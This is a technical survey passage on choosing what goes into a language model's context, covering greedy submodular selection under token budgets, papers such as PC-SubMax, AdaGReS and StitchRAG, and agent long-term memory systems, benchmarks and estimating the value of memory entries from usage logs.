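If a set's value is the sum of its items' values, a program can find the best set without trying every combination. It considers the items one at a time and keeps a table of the best total value for every budget from 1 token to $T$. With 50 items and 8,000 tokens, the table takes 400,000 steps. This method fails when items overlap, because an item's value then depends on which others are in the set, and the table records only totals. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *PC-SubMax* that it remains NP-hard even if all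 the items have the same length and the aim is only to cover as many different things as possible.

### Greedy selection by gain per token

Programs therefore use greedy algorithms, which build the set one item at a time and never remove an item they have added. Let $f(S)$ be the value of the set $S$. At each step, the program adds the item $e$ that still fits and has the highest marginal gain per token:

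$$\frac{f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S)}{c_e}$$

Dividing each item's value by its length stops a long passage from being chosen for its size alone, but it can also fail badly. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens and there are two items. One is 1 token long and has a value of 2, and the other is 100 tokens long and has a value of 100. The program takes the short item first because its ratio is higher (2 against 1). The long item no longer fits, so the total value is 2 when it could have been 100.

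The fix is to compare the finished set with the best single item and return whichever is worth more, which in the example is the 100-token item. When item values add up, this method always achieves at least half of the best possible value. Suppose we take items in order of value per token and stop at the first one that doesn't fit. The items taken so far, plus that one, are worth at least as much as any set within the budget, because they fill the whole budget with the items that have the most value per token. So either the items taken so far or the one that didn't fit must be worth at least half as much as the best set.

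### Overlap and diminishing returns

The next example has three passages, a budget of 1,000 tokens, and a value equal to the number of different facts in the context.

| Passage | Tokens | Facts | New facts per 1,000 tokens, at the start | After adding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1, 2, 3 | 7.5 | – |
| B | 400 | 1, 2, 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 300 | 4, 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Ranking passages by the number of facts in each selects A and B. They use 800 tokens, which leaves no room for C, and the context has four facts. Greedy selection also starts with A, but then recalculates how many new facts each remaining passage would add. B now adds only fact 4, while C adds facts 4 and 5, so greedy selection takes C and ends with all five facts in 700 tokens.

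The result depends on how the program breaks the tie between A and B, which have the same ratio. If it had started with B, C would have added one fact for 300 tokens and A one fact for 400. The program would have taken C, leaving no room for A, and ended with four facts. Greedy selection accounts for overlap but does not guarantee the best set.

Counting different facts is an example of a submodular function, one with diminishing returns. Formally, $f$ is submodular if, for every set $S$ inside a larger set $S'$ and every item $e$ outside both,

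$$f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(S' \cup \{e\}) - f(S')$$

The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers its value. Another common example is facility location, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Submodular Context Partitioning for In-Context Learning*, used to divide worked examples into varied groups. For each candidate in the pool, it takes the similarity to the closest chosen item, and adds these up:

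$$f(S) = \sum_{j} \max_{i \in S} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

A second copy of a chosen passage is no closer to anything than the first copy, so it adds nothing.

### How close greedy selection gets

If the limit is a number of items $k$ instead of a number of tokens, greedy selection on a monotone submodular function reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value, about 63%. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978. The argument has three steps:

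1. Adding all $k$ items of the best set to the current set would give a value at least as high as the best set alone, because the function is monotone.
2. Because returns diminish, the separate gains of those $k$ items add up to at least the remaining gap. At least one of them therefore closes $1/k$ of the gap or more.
3. The greedy program picks an item that is at least as good as that one, so the gap shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/k$ or better at every step.

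After $k$ steps, the gap is at most a fraction $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best value, and this fraction is below $1/e$ for every $k$. With five items, the gap is at most $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the best value.

Under a token budget, greedy selection by gain per token, with the single-item repair, is guaranteed to reach only about 32% of the best value. Restarting the greedy procedure from every combination of three items restores the 63% guarantee, but 50 candidates have 19,600 such combinations. These are worst-case figures, and greedy selection usually does much better.

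### PC-SubMax: a price on tokens as well as a limit

Zhang and colleagues apply this theory to shortening a prompt. Their program chooses sentences and keeps them in their original order. They maximise a surrogate objective that the program can calculate from the text:

$$\max_{S} \; U(S) - \ell(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(S) \le T$$

Here $c(S)$ is the total length of the chosen sentences and $\ell(S) = \lambda_{\text{tok}}\, c(S)/T$ is a price on tokens. The price lets the program stop before the budget is full if the remaining sentences add too little. The utility $U$ is a weighted sum of three terms:

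- Coverage is the share of the prompt's distinct words that appear in the chosen sentences.
- Diversity is $\log\det(I + K_S)$, where $K_S$ is the table of similarities between the chosen sentences and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first sentence adds 0.69. A second sentence on an unrelated subject adds another 0.69, while an exact copy of the first adds 0.41.
- Relevance is the sum of each sentence's similarity to the query. For questions that combine several facts, a sentence gets a bonus if it becomes relevant once the program has appended an earlier sentence to the query.

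Relevance adds up without any discount, so a copy of a relevant sentence earns full relevance twice. Only the other two terms discourage repetition.

Their algorithm starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the marginal gain in $U$ for every sentence that still fits.
2. Find the sentence that would raise $U - \ell$ the most. If adding it gives a better set than any recorded so far, record that set.
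3. Find the sentence with the highest gain per token, after subtracting twice its price. If the result is positive, add the sentence and return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

The program returns the best set it has recorded. The second step extends the single-item repair by looking for one valuable addition at every stage instead of only at the end. In the 100-token example, the program records the long item immediately and returns it, even though it continues building from the short one.

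Let $Q$ be the set that the algorithm returns and $O$ any set within the budget, including the best one. The guarantee is

$$U(Q) - \ell(Q) \;\ge\; \max\left\{0,\; \tfrac{1}{2}U(O) - \ell(O)\right\}$$

If the best set has a utility of 2 and a price of 0.05, its score is 1.95 and the algorithm scores at least 0.95. The guarantee halves the utility but subtracts the full price, so it becomes weaker as the price rises. The algorithm evaluates the utility at most about $n\kappa$ times, where $n$ is the number of sentences and $\kappa$ is the largest number that can fit. For 500 sentences with room for 50, that is about 25,000 evaluations, none of which calls the answering model.

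In tests with Qwen3-VL-32B as the answering model, the method outperformed five other compression tools on most measures. On school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with about 20% of the prompt kept, the model answered 91.8% correctly using this method, compared with 87.9% using PartPrompt, the strongest alternative. The method was also the fastest on four of six timed benchmarks.

The researchers also removed one term at a time and measured the F1 of answers on HotpotQA. F1 fell by 22 to 31 points out of 100 without relevance, by 1.5 to 6.1 without coverage, and by 0.6 to 4.7 without diversity. Coverage and diversity, the two terms that deal with overlap, therefore helped, but relevance mattered far more.

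### AdaGReS: penalising similar pairs

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), from 1998, is an older way to avoid repetition. It adds items one at a time, scoring each candidate by its relevance minus a penalty for its similarity to the closest item already chosen. The developer has to set the balance between relevance and penalty by hand.

*AdaGReS* turns this into a score for the whole set:

$$F(S) = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \text{sim}(q, i) \;-\; \beta \sum_{i<j \,\in\, S} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

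where $q$ is the query. The marginal gain of a passage is its relevance times $\alpha$, minus $\beta$ times its total similarity to the passages already chosen. At each step, the program adds the passage with the highest gain, and it stops when no gain is positive or the budget is full.

The method sets $\beta$ separately for each query. Dividing the token budget by the average passage length gives the expected number of passages, $\bar{k}$. The program then chooses $\beta$ so that the expected gain reaches zero at about that number. If the average relevance is $\bar{r}$ and the average similarity between passages is $\bar{s}$, this gives roughly

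$$\beta \approx \frac{\alpha \bar{r}}{\bar{k}\,\bar{s}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a budget of 2,000 tokens, 200-token passages, $\bar{r} = 0.6$ and $\bar{s} = 0.3$, the penalty weight is 0.2. Halving the budget doubles the weight to 0.4, because a smaller budget leaves less room for repetition.

A penalty set from averages can still admit a duplicate. Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ and the program has chosen five passages. A near-copy of one of them has relevance 0.8, similarity 0.95 to that passage and similarity 0.3 to each of the other four. Its gain is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 2.15 = 0.37$. A new passage with relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.3 to each of the five has a gain of $0.6 - 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.30$, so the program takes the near-copy. A function that counts new facts would give the near-copy almost no gain.

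The algorithm also compares gains without dividing by length. This does little harm when passages are similar in length, but otherwise it favours long ones.

The paper claims that greedy selection is close to optimal because the objective is approximately submodular when passages are not very similar to one another. If similarities are non-negative, the objective is exactly submodular, since a passage's penalty cannot shrink as the set grows. But it is not monotone, because adding a passage can lower the score. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection requires a monotone objective and a fixed number of items, so it does not carry over directly to this objective under a token budget.

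### Choosing from an agent's whole history

An agent can select from more than retrieved passages. *PACMS* (Ghulyani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats memory entries, conversation turns and tool outputs as a single pool, and selects from it by relevance each time the program assembles the context. The paper criticises the usual approach, recency truncation, which keeps the latest material and drops the oldest. Suppose a customer gives their router's model number in the second message and asks about that model in the sixtieth. Truncation may have dropped the number by then but kept a long, irrelevant tool result from a minute ago.

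A single pool also lets a short note compete with a long tool output for the same tokens. However, the scores then have to be comparable across very different kinds of text, which is difficult. A turn such as "yes, the second one" has little in common with any later query, but the conversation may make no sense without it. Selecting again at every call can also change the start of the context, which makes a prompt cache less useful.

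### Splitting the budget between passages

A program can also keep part of an item instead of all or none of it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *StitchRAG*, calculate how much of each retrieved passage to keep. They ask a language model whether the passage is useful for the query, and turn the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a relevance score $R$ between 0 and 1. The share $r$ to keep is the one that maximises

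$$R \log(1 + r) - \beta r^2$$

The logarithm expresses diminishing returns from a longer extract, and the squared term stands for the cost of processing it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r^* = \min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2R}{\beta}} - 1\right),\; 1\right\}$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the value Kim and colleagues use, a passage with $R = 1$ stays whole, one with $R = 0.5$ keeps 62% of its length, and one with $R = 0.1$ keeps 17%.

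Within each share, the program first keeps sentences that contain a possible answer or a distinctive word from the query. It fills any remaining space with other sentences that share words with the query, and then with sentences from the start of the passage. Another model then writes short connecting text between the extracts without changing them.

This formula doesn't limit the total length of the context, so the length depends on how many passages seem relevant. It also treats each passage separately, so it would keep two copies of a highly relevant passage in full.

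Kim and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions from each of five datasets, retrieving nine passages per question. F1 was higher on all five than with the complete passages. The gain was 7.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and between 0.7 and 2.9 points on the others, and chance could explain some of these smaller gains. The scores reflect the sentence selection and the added links as well as the split.

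Shortening items before selection changes which ones fit. Guan and colleagues therefore report two procedures separately. One selects items and then compresses them, so compression doesn't affect the selection. The other compresses every candidate first, then selects using the compressed lengths. In the example with three passages, compressing A and B to 350 tokens each without losing any facts would let all three fit in the budget.

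### Testing a submodular packer

Bala tested whether this kind of optimisation improves answers. The objective is a weighted sum of four terms, each monotone and submodular:

- relevance, based on the words a snippet shares with the query (weight 1.0);
- the share of the query's words that the set covers (0.5);
- how well the set represents the whole pool of candidates, up to a cap that stops near-duplicates from raising the score (0.4);
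- spread across source documents, calculated as the sum of the square roots of the relevance taken from each document (0.3).

The square root rewards variety, because four units of relevance count as 2 if they come from one document and as 4 if they come from four different documents. The program selects snippets by gain per token and then compares the result with the best single snippet. Bala uses the algorithm for its practical performance and claims no guarantee for it.

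The main test was the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, which used a 160-token budget and a 3-billion-parameter model. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | F1 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular packer | 0.451 | 145.5 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 0.429 | 152.1 |
| MMR | 0.410 | 151.7 |
| Ranking and truncating | 0.400 | 151.1 |
| Compression with LLMLingua-2 | 0.326 | 129.6 |

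Compression used fewer tokens, but this doesn't explain its low score, since truncation with a budget of 128 tokens scored 0.368. The packer's lead over truncation is the most reliable result. It ranged from 0.029 to 0.066 on HotpotQA, and was significant with answering models from three families, with four model sizes and at four budgets.

The packer's lead over the hand-tuned rule is much less certain, because the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in most of Bala's other comparisons. The rule prefers snippets that contain new query words and come from documents not yet used, so it approximates two of the packer's four terms. Bala concludes that switching to the packer should improve results for developers who truncate but make little difference for those who already have a well-tuned rule.

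On one seed of the main test, 81% of the packer's gain over the rule came from 37 questions where the packer put the answer in the context and the rule did not. The packer also included text from every needed document on 289 questions, compared with 256 for the rule.

Neither the packer nor truncation can include a document that the retriever missed. On MuSiQue, the retriever found every needed document for only 18% of questions, and the packer did no better than truncation (a difference of −0.003).

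### Answers can get worse as items are added

The strongest guarantees assume a monotone function, meaning that adding an item never lowers its value, but adding passages can lower answer quality. In *Submodular Ground-Set Pruning*, Kuhnle (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model 199 HotpotQA questions, each with ten passages, two of which were needed. For 77 questions (38.7%), the model scored a higher F1 with only the first few passages than with all ten.

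This figure probably overstates the problem. Each question had up to nine shorter versions of the context, and the question counted if the model succeeded with any one of them. If the model's answers vary for other reasons, some of those successes are luck.

Larger contexts show the same effect. Pardawala and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about conversation histories of around 100,000 tokens. The model answered 63.2% correctly with the full history and 71.1% with 32,000 tokens that the program had selected by similarity of meaning. Stronger models may lose less from the extra text.

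Kuhnle's remedy is to include the harm in the objective:

$$\hat{f}(S) = \text{FL}(S) - \theta(|S|)$$

Here FL is the facility-location function and $\theta$ is a penalty that grows faster as the number of passages rises. Kuhnle estimated the penalty from a language model's actual scores. If a fourth passage would add 0.5 to FL but raise the penalty by 0.7, the program would stop at three, even with room left in the budget. The token price in PC-SubMax works similarly, but it reflects the cost of tokens, not the harm from distracting passages.

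On 50 questions, the model's F1 was 0.599 with three passages chosen using this objective, 0.556 with the original ten, and 0.641 with only the two needed passages. With so few questions, the difference between 0.599 and 0.556 could easily be chance, and the corresponding exact-match scores (0.42 and 0.40) differ by a single question.

Guarantees are weaker without monotonicity. For non-monotone submodular functions with a limit on the number of items, the best known algorithm guarantees 40.1% of the best value, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 47.8%. Kuhnle shows that narrowing the pool is easier, because an algorithm can cut a large pool to a smaller one that still contains, for every set size up to a chosen limit, a set worth almost half of the best value. This suits a two-stage system, in which a simple formula narrows the pool and a slower method makes the final choice.

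### Items that change one another's effect

Submodularity also fails for items that are useful only together, such as the order record and manual entry in the previous section, because the second item adds more than the first. A greedy program that scores items by how much they improve the answers would give each a score of zero on its own and might choose neither.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's instructions: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component adds a block of text to the instructions. Liu ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each combination on 100 HotpotQA questions.

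The 32 scores allow 325 tests of submodularity. Each test compares a component's gain when added to a smaller combination with its gain when added to a larger one that includes the smaller. In 183 tests (56.3%), the gain was greater with the larger combination, which violates submodularity. For example, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered F1 from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised F1 from 0.160 to 0.254.

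The violation count is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 43% to 66%, and Liu does not claim that the rate differs from chance. A model that adds one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores. If the effects were fixed, each component would have the same true gain in both combinations, and random error alone would produce violations in about half of the tests.

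Liu bases the case against submodularity on another measure, the submodularity ratio. This ratio should be at least 1 for a submodular function, but its median was 0.52, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.71. Random error can also push the ratio down when gains are small. None of the 20 largest violations was individually significant after correction for the number of tests.

Liu concludes that greedy selection is unreliable, but the paper's own results contradict its main example. On GSM8K, the paper describes greedy selection as stopping at tool use alone, with 22% accuracy, while the best combination reached 43%. However, tool use with reflection scored 33%, so a greedy program would add reflection and then structured reasoning, which gives the best combination. Greedy selection also finds a top-scoring combination in the full HotpotQA results for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter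 models. Greedy selection can therefore still choose well when a violation removes the guarantee.

The interactions were also smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the study. It scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with the combinations from tool use alone to all five components.

### The guarantees apply to the surrogate

Every guarantee in this section compares the value of the chosen set with the best possible value of the same formula. If a program reaches 63% of the maximum for a score based on shared words and similar embeddings, the answers may still be anywhere from the best possible to all wrong. The formula is submodular because its designers built it that way, so its submodularity is not evidence of how the answering model responds to the set.

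In Kuhnle's experiment, four ways of narrowing the pool each kept a set of three passages with the highest possible surrogate score. When the model answered from three passages chosen out of each narrowed pool, F1 was 0.599, 0.595, 0.509 and 0.431. Random narrowing kept a set with 79% of the best surrogate score and led to an F1 of 0.274. The lowest surrogate score went with the worst answers, but F1 varied widely among the four pools that kept a top-scoring set.

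Improving the surrogate may therefore help more than improving the algorithm that maximises it. Pardawala and colleagues compared two measures of relevance, using the same packing rule and a budget of 32,000 tokens. Word matching did better on BABILong, with 46.2% accuracy against 30.3% for similarity of meaning, but worse on LongMemEval, where it scored 68.1% against 71.1%.

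## Deciding what an agent recalls from long-term memory

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent's long-term memory with ordinary retrieval, which reads passages from a fixed collection. An agent writes its own memory, so the entries can include its mistakes. The store also grows with use, and entries go out of date.

Suppose a customer tells the router company's assistant in January that they own an R200, and in March that they have replaced it with an R300. The store may contain both statements. When the customer writes in April that their router keeps losing its connection, both statements are about equally similar to the message, but only the March one is still true.

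### What to write

The agent has to decide what to write to long-term memory before anyone knows which questions will come. It can store the exact words, a list of extracted facts, or a summary.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of LightMem, an open-source memory system, that differed only in what they kept of the user's messages. They used LongMemEval, the chat-history benchmark from the previous section, and LoCoMo, which asks questions about long conversations between two people. Scores are out of 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

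| What the store keeps | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 38.9 | 31.4 |
| Original wording with filler removed | 38.6 | 19.1 |
| Summary of each session | 15.6 | 17.4 |

Removing filler barely hurt performance on LoCoMo but hurt it a lot on LongMemEval, where many questions depend on an exact name or date. More thorough extraction can also hurt performance. Switching MemOS, another memory system, from fast to fine-grained extraction raised its LongMemEval score from 26.1 to 30.2 but cut its LoCoMo score from 40.8 to 5.0, though a fall that large may partly reflect a fault in the set-up. Storage costs little compared with model calls, so a sensible default is to keep the original text and use extracted facts as an index to it.

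### When the facts change

A memory system can handle a changed fact by overwriting the old one. A language model compares the new fact with similar stored entries and decides whether to add the new fact, update an existing entry or delete one. The memory service sold by the company Mem0 originally worked this way. If the model deletes an entry by mistake, the information is permanently lost.

Another way is to keep the old entry and record when it stopped being true, as Zep, a rival product, does. ENGRAM, the system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), uses a bi-temporal design, which records when each fact was true and when the system learned it. The second date lets a developer reconstruct what the agent had on record when it gave an old answer.

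The agent can also add new entries without changing old ones. Mem0 switched to this approach in April 2026. It now extracts new facts in a single model call, and Mem0 states that "nothing is overwritten". Writing to memory this way takes less computation, but the system has to work out at recall which of two conflicting entries is current.

Zhou and colleagues tested systems on LongMemEval questions whose answers had changed during the history. Zep's answers contained the correct text 44.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Cognee, which also stores facts as a graph. The model scored 20.0% when given either the full history or the results of a simple embedding search, and Mem0's earlier design scored 15.6%. All these percentages match whole numbers out of 45, so Zep probably answered 20 of 45 questions correctly, and the full-history and embedding-search baselines 9 each. That gap is unlikely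 to be chance, but the three-question difference between Zep and Cognee could easily be.

The accuracy came with long processing times. Including the time to build the memory store, Zep took 155 seconds per query and Cognee took 117, compared with 3.7 for LightMem.

### Scoring entries at recall

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues simulated a town of characters and ranked each character's memories by a score combining recency, importance and relevance to the situation. Many later systems use a variation of this score.

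OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, stores short lessons from earlier work in what it calls a playbook. Its score for a lesson is

$$s = 0.5E + 0.3R + 0.2\,\text{sim}$$

where $E$ is the lesson's effectiveness, $R$ falls as the lesson ages, and $\text{sim}$ is its similarity to the query. Every five messages, a model reviews the agent's recent work, identifies errors and their causes, and labels lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral. These labels determine $E$. A second component, the curator, then adds, rewrites, relabels or removes lessons.

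Suppose one lesson is to run the tests before saving, with $E = 0.9$, $R = 0.9$ and a similarity of 0.1. Another explains the agent's exact current error, but it is old and has little track record, with $E = 0.5$, $R = 0.2$ and a similarity of 0.9. The first scores 0.74 and the second 0.49. These weights suit general working habits, which are useful whatever the query. They would work badly for customer records, where a recent and often useful entry is worthless if it is about the wrong customer.

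Similarity search also has limits. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on LoCoMo, the F1 of answers based on simple embedding search fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the evidence moved further back in the conversation. Adding a planning step, in which a model works out what to search for before searching, raised the recall of a system called SimpleMem from 86.4% to 90.6% and its F1 from 18.7 to 20.7.

### How many entries to load

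Research tests often load 3 to 10 memory entries, but commercial systems can load far more. Mem0 reports results for the top 200 entries, about 7,000 tokens, and for the top 50, about 1,700 tokens. Each entry is therefore around 35 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

Loading more entries helps when the evidence is scattered. A-MEM, which links related notes to one another, had the needed evidence in its top five results for 69.5% of LoCoMo questions and in its top ten for 85.9%. SimpleMem ranked the right entry first more often than A-MEM (39.0% of questions) but fell behind it in the longer lists. The best number of entries to load depends on the memory system, the length of the entries and how easily extra text distracts the answering model.

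### A graph of facts and a folder of files

Zep does most of its work when it writes:

1. It stores the conversation and uses a model to extract relations in a fixed format, such as "customer owns R200".
2. A checking step looks for relations that the model invented.
3. When a new relation contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as no longer valid but does not delete it.
4. At recall, it searches by meaning, by shared words and by following links in the graph, all at once. It merges the three rankings, and another model rescores the results.

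*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentRunbook-C, a memory system for agents that operate websites. It saves the record of each past task as files and leaves most of the processing until recall. When a question arrives, the system creates a workspace containing the question, instructions for gathering evidence, a summary of the store, and a script for inspecting the files. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then searches the files as it would search a software project and returns a short note with the most useful extracts. A separate model uses these extracts to answer the question.

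Their other design, AgentRunbook-R, falls between the two. As it writes to memory, it builds three collections: extracts from the screens the agent saw, descriptions of how actions changed those screens, and notes on procedures. At recall, a model writes separate search queries for each collection and can skip collections that seem irrelevant.

### Results beside a plain baseline

A memory system should at least beat the simplest alternatives, which are giving the model the full history or running a plain similarity search. The next table includes *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), which introduces the StateMem system. Scores are comparable only within a row.

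| Test | Memory system | Score | Plain baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, in *Less Context, More Accuracy* | ENGRAM | 83.6% | Full history | 73.2% |
| LongMemEval, in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | StateMem | 65.6% | Full history | 66.6% |
| The same test | Mem0 | 59.4% | Full history | 66.6% |
| LoCoMo, questions about time (F1), in Zhou and colleagues | Cognee | 28.1 | Full history | 26.9 |
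| The same test | Cognee | 28.1 | Simple search | 7.9 |
| LongMemEval-V2, 25 million tokens | AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | Simple search | 42.8% |
| LongMemEval-V2, 115 million tokens | AgentRunbook-C | 70.1% | Simple search | 38.1% |

ENGRAM beat the full history by 10.4 points over 500 questions, which is too large a lead to be chance, and it used 9,600 tokens per question instead of 79,000. StateMem only matched the full history. The two studies used different systems and set-ups, so they do not settle whether memory usually improves accuracy when the history fits in the window, but the evidence that it saves tokens is much clearer.

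The histories in LongMemEval-V2 are far too long for any context window. Plain Codex, searching the files without Wu and colleagues' additions, scored 69.9% on the smaller version, so most of AgentRunbook-C's lead came from using a coding agent. AgentRunbook-C took 108 seconds per question, compared with 177 for plain Codex, 27 for AgentRunbook-R (58.6%) and 0.1 for simple search. The comparison favours the coding agents because they ran on GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, directed AgentRunbook-R.

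Published headline scores are much higher than most of those in the table. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, and Mem0's *The token efficient memory algorithm* (2026) reports 94.4% and 92.5%. The same product can score very differently from one paper to another. Zep scores 71.2% on LongMemEval in *Agent Zero Memory*'s comparison but 48.0% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Mem0's figures come from its paid platform, which includes improvements that the free version lacks.

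*Less Context, More Accuracy* lists some causes of distorted scores: cutting the history short, using a custom judge, and letting the full history leak into a context that should contain only retrieved entries. Running a full-history baseline with the same model and judge would expose many of these problems.

### What the benchmarks leave out

*Agent Zero Memory* describes LongMemEval and LoCoMo as nearly saturated. It tested eight models with the same memory, and all scored between 92.2% and 95.6% on LongMemEval, which its authors take as evidence that the memory matters more than the model. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a better model to score higher.

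LoCoMo's histories are short by current standards. Wu and colleagues put the average conversation at about 16,000 tokens, and Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) puts it at about 26,000. A million-token window could hold either dozens of times over. At Fable 5.2's standard rate, reading 26,000 tokens costs 21 cents and reading 7,000 costs 6 cents, so the main reason to use a memory system on LoCoMo is to save money. BEAM, a newer benchmark, has histories of up to 10 million tokens. Mem0 scores 64.1 on it at 1 million tokens and 48.6 at 10 million.

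Most of these benchmarks also test conversation rather than work. LongMemEval-V2 instead tests what an agent should have learned from using a website, including its layout, its procedures, its recurring problems, and which assumptions do not hold there. The questions about recurring problems are the hardest. Even when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the relevant extracts and notes, it answered only 46.7% of them correctly, compared with 86.3% overall.

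Researchers have studied forgetting less than remembering. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), tests whether answers combine information from several sessions and avoid facts that the user has since changed. StateMemBench, from the StateMem paper, has 322 questions about the current state of something that changed during a history of about 165 or 600 turns.

None of these scores measures whether an entry was useful, so a developer who wants to remove poor entries has to estimate each entry's value from the agent's own records.

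### What a usage log can identify

An agent's log records which entries it loaded for each query and whether it succeeded. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) argues that how much a developer can learn from this log about the value of each entry depends on how the agent chose the entries, and that under the usual method, top-k retrieval, the developer can learn very little.

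In the simplest model, the expected result is a baseline $b$, the success rate with no memory, plus the value $v_i$ of each entry in the loaded set $S$. If every query loads exactly $k$ entries, then for any number $s$,

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} v_i = (b - ks) + \sum_{i \in S} (v_i + s)$$

The two sides make the same predictions but give every entry a different value. Suppose $k = 5$ and the agent succeeds on 70% of queries, whichever entries it loads. Its success rate without memory might be 50%, with each entry adding 4 points, or 70%, with the entries having no effect, or 90%, with each entry subtracting 4 points. All three possibilities fit the log equally well, and more queries of the same kind would not distinguish them. Behnam proves that the problem remains when entries also have joint effects and each entry's value is its Shapley value, the average gain described earlier.

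The log can still determine the differences between entries' values. For four entries, six queries that each load a different pair are enough. Adding a query that loads one entry and another that loads three determines all four values. In a larger store, the differences are enough to choose which five entries to load, but not to decide whether five is too many or whether an entry is worth keeping at all.

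Other patterns hide even the differences:

- If the agent never loads an entry, the log has no evidence about it, and any value fits.
- If it always loads two entries together, the log can determine at most their combined value.
- If each question has its own set of entries and the agent answers it once, the log can determine at most one value per question.

Behnam checked 14 standard benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that no value was determined. The check needs no model calls because it depends only on which entries the agent loaded together.

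A program that fits values to such a log will still produce a number for every entry, without indicating that the number is arbitrary. OpenDev's effectiveness labels have a related weakness, because a lesson that never reaches the context cannot be labelled helpful, and its low score then keeps it out.

### Changing what the agent loads

Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, first tests which values the log determines. It estimates those with confidence intervals and reports the rest as undetermined. It treats entries with identical loading histories as one unit. It also changes future retrieval so that later logs contain more information, in three ways:

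1. All queries share one store.
2. The number of entries varies from query to query, for example between 3, 5 and 8.
3. About 40% of the places go to the entries that the agent has loaded least often, chosen from the 20 most similar to the query. The most similar entries fill the rest.

Varying only the number of entries recalled still leaves their values ambiguous in the log, because for a given question the top three entries are always part of the top five, and the top five are part of the top eight. Behnam compared several rules on a shared store built from HotpotQA, the multi-document question set used in earlier experiments.

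| Retrieval rule | Entries with a determined value | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar entries, number varied | 0.1% | – |
| LEDGER | 79.7% | −2.6 points |
| Random entries for 10% of queries | 0.1% | −3.0 points |
| Random entries for 30% of queries | 98.9% | −13.3 points |
| Random noise added to similarity scores | 98.3% | −14.0 points |

The random rules can choose from the whole store, so they often replace useful entries with irrelevant ones. LEDGER's replacements at least resemble the query. LEDGER's loss came from questions where ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence (−6.9 points). On the other questions, the change was within the margin of error (+0.7 points). On LoCoMo, where ordinary retrieval found only 24% of the evidence, LEDGER raised accuracy from 19.1% to 21.7%.

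The 79.7% figure depends on a favourable log, which repeated each of 300 questions 24 times. Few real agents receive the same question that often. On two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER determined 32.1% of values, compared with 19.3% for ordinary retrieval. Merging the LongMemEval histories into one shared store lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 26.0%, although this also mixed the chats of different users, which a real assistant should keep apart.

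Even a determined value may not be causal. If the agent loads an entry about refunds only when customers ask about refunds, and these questions are harder than average, the entry will appear to lower the success rate even if it helps. Behnam acknowledges this and describes the estimates as associations.

Behnam also has not shown that LEDGER's estimated values lead to better decisions about which memory entries to keep. In a simulation that kept 30% of the entries, the agent succeeded on an average of 5.5 of 300 tasks when LEDGER chose the entries and 7.1 when they were chosen by a simple average of past results. Choosing by the true values gave only 6.5, so the simulation was a poor test. Behnam did not complete the planned test on real data.

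### Testing one entry that the agent never loads

If an assistant loads five entries per query and a certain entry always ranks sixth, that entry is never loaded, so even 1,000 queries provide no evidence of whether it is useful. A developer can test it with a small randomised experiment.

The developer changes the program so that, whenever the entry ranks sixth, it has a 10% chance of being loaded as an extra entry. Over 1,000 eligible queries, the program loads it about 100 times and leaves it out about 900 times. If the assistant succeeds on about 70% of queries, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

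$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{900}\right)} \approx 0.048$$

or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends almost 10 points either way. A measured gain of 8 points would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive. To detect a true gain of 5 points with 80% power, the program would have to load the entry about 730 times, which takes 7,300 eligible queries at a 10% rate. Loading it half the time would cut the standard error for 1,000 queries to 2.9 points, but it would expose more customers to an entry that might be wrong.

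Because chance decides when the entry appears, the queries in the two groups are equally hard on average, which removes the bias in the refund example. The program has to record every eligible query, including those where it left the entry out, because those form the comparison group. The result applies to queries where the entry ranks sixth and may not hold for others.

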